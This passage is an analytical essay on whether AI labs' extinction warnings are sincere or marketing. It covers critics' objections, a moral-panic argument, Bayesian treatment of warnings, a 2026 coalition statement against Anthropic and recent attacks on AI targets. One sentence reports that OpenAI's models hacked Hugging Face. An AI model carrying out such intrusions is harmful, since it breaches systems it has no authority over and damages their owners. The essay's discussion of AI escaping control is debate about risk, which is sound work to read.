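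One objection is that even if a superintelligent AI wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human being. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but finds it weak on this point. He thinks people who predict doom underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

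This is a good objection to the claim that "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade". It matters less for existential risk in the wider sense, since a permanent loss of control wouldn't require an AI to kill everyone. Marcus doesn't think AI is safe, either. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October he predicted AI would cause deaths and called self-regulation inadequate.

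He also objects that extinction talk has made the real risks worse. He says venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone screams that AI will kill everyone, which makes the companies more powerful, and he considers that very dangerous in itself. He makes a version of the distraction objection too, arguing that implausible dangers draw attention away from plausible ones. He adds that none of the safety research that worried donors have paid for has produced a working solution to the core problem.

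Marcus gives no figures to show that warnings cause investment, but the history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports a weaker version of his claim. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared what AI might do if others controlled it, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Fear of AI therefore helped create two of the companies now competing to build it, but by motivating their founders rather than attracting customers.

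### A moral panic that starts at the top

The harshest version comes from Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They use the sociologist Stanley Cohen's concept of a moral panic, in which public outrage about some threat to society's values far exceeds the actual harm. In Cohen's account, a panic usually develops like this:

1. A fairly minor incident gets exaggerated coverage.
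2. Politicians and other public figures condemn a group, which becomes the "folk devil".
3. Experts offer diagnoses and remedies.
4. Institutions bring in controls, which often outlast the panic.

Luccioni and LaCroix think AI alarm follows this pattern with two differences. The main alarmists are the frontier labs' executives, chief scientists and investors instead of outside moralists, and the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of the labs' own software instead of a marginal group of people. They say the industry "actively cultivated and weaponised" the alarm because it makes products look powerful and inevitable. It can also lead to licensing rules that small competitors can't afford, and it makes a company's security failure look like a machine's strange behaviour.

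They add that "AI" covers so many technologies that opponents often don't say what they oppose. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use. By treating all this as one powerful thing, protesters may strengthen the image of AI that the companies promote.

The point about licensing is reasonable, and Luccioni and LaCroix rightly say that it depends on how a law is written. Their central claim has less support. Calling something a moral panic requires knowing that the fear exceeds the danger. Whether this is true of extinction is the question in dispute, and no count of past harms can answer it. They list six headlines as evidence that alarm is prominent, but these don't show who set out to create it. Companies can also benefit from a fear they didn't plan. And the most prominent demands from people who fear extinction, such as a ban on superintelligence,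 would hurt the frontier labs far more than their smaller competitors.

### What the replies do and don't answer

Defenders of the warnings often point first to what the speakers sacrificed. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, Hinton left a senior job at Google, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose OpenAI shares worth millions of dollars to be able to criticise the company. These sacrifices are strong evidence that they weren't advertising for their employers. This evidence doesn't rebut Ball and Marcus, who already accept that the speakers are sincere.

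Yudkowsky and Soares give several other replies on their book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. One is that the warnings are older than the companies. They say they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they advised Dario Amodei against his plan to keep making models larger. This disproves the claim that the industry invented the argument, but not Merchant's claim, because a company can use a fear it didn't invent.

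They also point to people with nothing to sell. In 2023, Lina Khan, who then led the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15%. Members of Congress and academics have also expressed concern. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a chatbot to promote, but they have a book, and their institute depends on donations. Marcus estimates that people who predict doom have raised close to a billion dollars, so campaigners have financial interests too, though much smaller ones than the companies'.

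Another reply is that the labs often play the danger down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When he addressed Congress in May 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not this threat. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction, which weakens the example. But the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have also mostly dismissed or avoided the subject. That would be surprising if talk of extinction were such effective advertising.

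Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reply that this dispute matters little, because whether talking about danger is profitable doesn't determine whether the danger is real. A firm that sells smoke alarms benefits from talk of house fires, but the fires are still real. To find out whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, people have to study the technology, not the motives of those who talk about it.

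That is logically correct, but most people can't assess the technical argument. They have to decide how much to trust those who can, and motives are relevant to that decision.

### How much should a warning change your mind?

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should count. It multiplies the odds that the danger is real by how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't:

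odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger real) / P(warning | danger not real)

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. Among 1,000 imaginary worlds, the danger would be real in 50. The table uses invented numbers to compare two kinds of warning.

| | Warning that comes easily | Warning that comes rarely |
|---|---|---|
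| Chance of the warning if the danger is real | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of the warning if it isn't | 60% | 10% |
| How many times more likely if the danger is real | 1.5 | 6 |
| Dangerous worlds with a warning | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Safe worlds with a warning | 570 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Probability of danger after the warning | 45/615 ≈ 7% | 30/125 = 24% |

The second speaker is less likely to warn when the danger is real, but their warning is much more informative because they rarely give one without cause. People who dismiss the warnings as marketing are in effect placing AI executives in the first column or lower. If executives would warn equally often whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 5%. Someone who decides that every warning is hype should therefore return to their earlier estimate, not to zero.

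A warning can be stronger evidence of danger if the speaker has given reassurance when the evidence was good, such as a tester who has cleared earlier models. It also helps if the speaker reports something they are in a position to know, such as a test result, instead of a general opinion, or if the warning harms their own interests. But speaking against one's own interests mainly shows sincerity, and a sincere person can be wrong. Someone who has feared AI for twenty years may be equally willing to give up a fortune whether AI is safe or dangerous.

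By this standard, Coxon's prediction was closer to the first kind than the size of his audience suggests, because he offered little evidence that outsiders didn't already have. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was probably more informative than his 10% figure or anything else he said, since he leads the research and would know. The admission also makes a poor advertisement. Investors may be attracted to a company that says its product is powerful, but they are more likely to worry if it says it doesn't know how to control the next one.

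The number of people giving warnings can also mislead. Three independent warnings, each 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would raise a 5% estimate of the danger's probability to about 15%. If all three people had read the same book and worked in the same building, their warnings might be little more evidence than a single warning.

Credibility also depends on what speakers do, and a lab that warns of extinction but keeps building AI is less convincing than one that stops. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that in June 2023 Marcus, who had signed the pause letter but not the one-sentence statement about extinction, asked people who believed in the risk and were still developing AI, "why are you working on this at all?"

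### Anthropic's own warnings as the case against it

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners publicly attacked the company over that inconsistency. *The MisAnthropic Statement* begins with Anthropic's warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, and says that the company "races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

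The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement Amodei had signed, organised the new one. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the center's charges:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

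The signers include Soares, Marcus and leaders of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, and Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI doom. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that they "disagree on almost everything". They could all sign because the text only reports Anthropic's claim that AI might escape human control, without endorsing it. A safety campaigner can also read the complaint about "self-serving regulation" as an objection to weak laws, while an accelerationist can read it as an objection to laws that burden Anthropic's competitors.

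If Anthropic's warnings are true, it is building something that could escape human control, and if they are exaggerated, it is misleading people. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), describes its leaders' answer that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares isn't certain what is right in that situation, but he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances, which he thinks Anthropic has failed to do.

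Soares also describes Amodei's response when Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Avoiding the question would be strange if extinction warnings were Anthropic's sales pitch, since millions were watching and a share sale was two months away. The episode fits Soares's charge of evasiveness better than the sales pitch theory.

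The sale went ahead despite the statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had seen years of warnings from Anthropic and a recent attack on the company. The result shows that neither deterred enough of them to prevent a record sale, but it can't show that the warnings attracted any investors.

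The attack could discourage AI companies from talking about the danger. Anthropic became a target largely because it had done so, while rivals that say less about it faced no such statement. The Center for AI Safety also has a small credibility problem. It says in its newsletter that it led the statement, but in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it says that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing.

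### Crying wolf

Even sincere warnings might do damage if people hear too many and nothing happens. The usual example is GPT-2, a text-writing program that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers called GPT-2 the AI that was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

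GPT-2 doesn't fit the fable very well. OpenAI warned about misuse, not extinction, and admitted it wasn't sure that holding the model back was right. The flood of machine-written text did come, though later and from much better models. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that AI now writes, or helps write, 35% of new websites.

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model could find serious security flaws. Some commentators recalled GPT-2 and again suspected hype. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which showed that it was a mistake to treat GPT-2 as a reason to ignore warnings about AI and hacking.

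Predictions with dates carry a bigger risk to credibility. Kokotajlo's best-known scenario has 2027 in its title, and Coxon warned that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If people are still alive in 2031, critics will quote that warning, even though he said only "could". Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the track record of such predictions can only look bad.

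The higher the probability of extinction a forecaster gave, the more trust they should lose if it doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecaster understands the danger, and that the danger is negligible if the forecaster doesn't. If the forecaster gave a 50% chance of extinction by 2030 and everyone survives, the listener's confidence in them should fall from 20% to about 11% (0.10/0.90). If the forecaster said 10%, it should fall only to about 18% (0.18/0.98). It is sensible to lose some confidence after a false alarm, but surviving the decade would be very weak evidence against someone like Hubinger. Forecasters could make themselves easier to judge by also predicting nearer events, such as which security tests AI will pass in the coming year.

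No experiment seems to have tested whether extinction warnings or failed forecasts lower trust in AI safety researchers. The "Doomsday" packet in Hou and colleagues' experiment lowered readers' confidence in safety testing, but that is a judgement about the tests, not the people who give warnings.

Research on weather warnings gives some idea of how people may respond to warnings about AI. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. In a 2015 laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms had no clear effect on how often people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost made them follow it more often. This is a modest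 argument for giving probabilities in warnings about AI, though people can't check an estimate of extinction risk the next morning, as they can a frost forecast.

### Violence in 2026

A more serious worry is that someone who believes AI will kill everyone may feel justified in attacking the people who build it. Axios, along with Luccioni and LaCroix, describes four attacks on people or property.

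| Target | What happened | Known link to a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's home | Police arrested a man in April for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail | Someone with the suspect's name had written anti-AI essays and used PauseAI's Discord chat server |
| An Indianapolis legislator's home | Gunfire hit the house | A note read "no more data centers" |
| A data centre under construction in Amsterdam | Activists threw balloons filled with acid | Opposition to AI |
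| Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal | Vandals damaged the building | Graffiti read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" |

Only the attack on Altman's home has a reported connection to a group that campaigns on extinction, and that connection is weak. The San Francisco Chronicle, cited by Axios, matched the suspect's name to a user of the group's chat server, but the user may be a different person, and using the server isn't the same as acting for the group. Axios gives no motive and quotes nobody who blames extinction warnings for the attack. It treats the violence as part of a wider resistance to AI that includes protests against data centres and fear of losing jobs. In Indianapolis and Montréal, the attackers' own words were about data centres. The vandals in Montréal also targeted an institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause extinction.

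Altman didn't dismiss the fear after the attack on his home. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".
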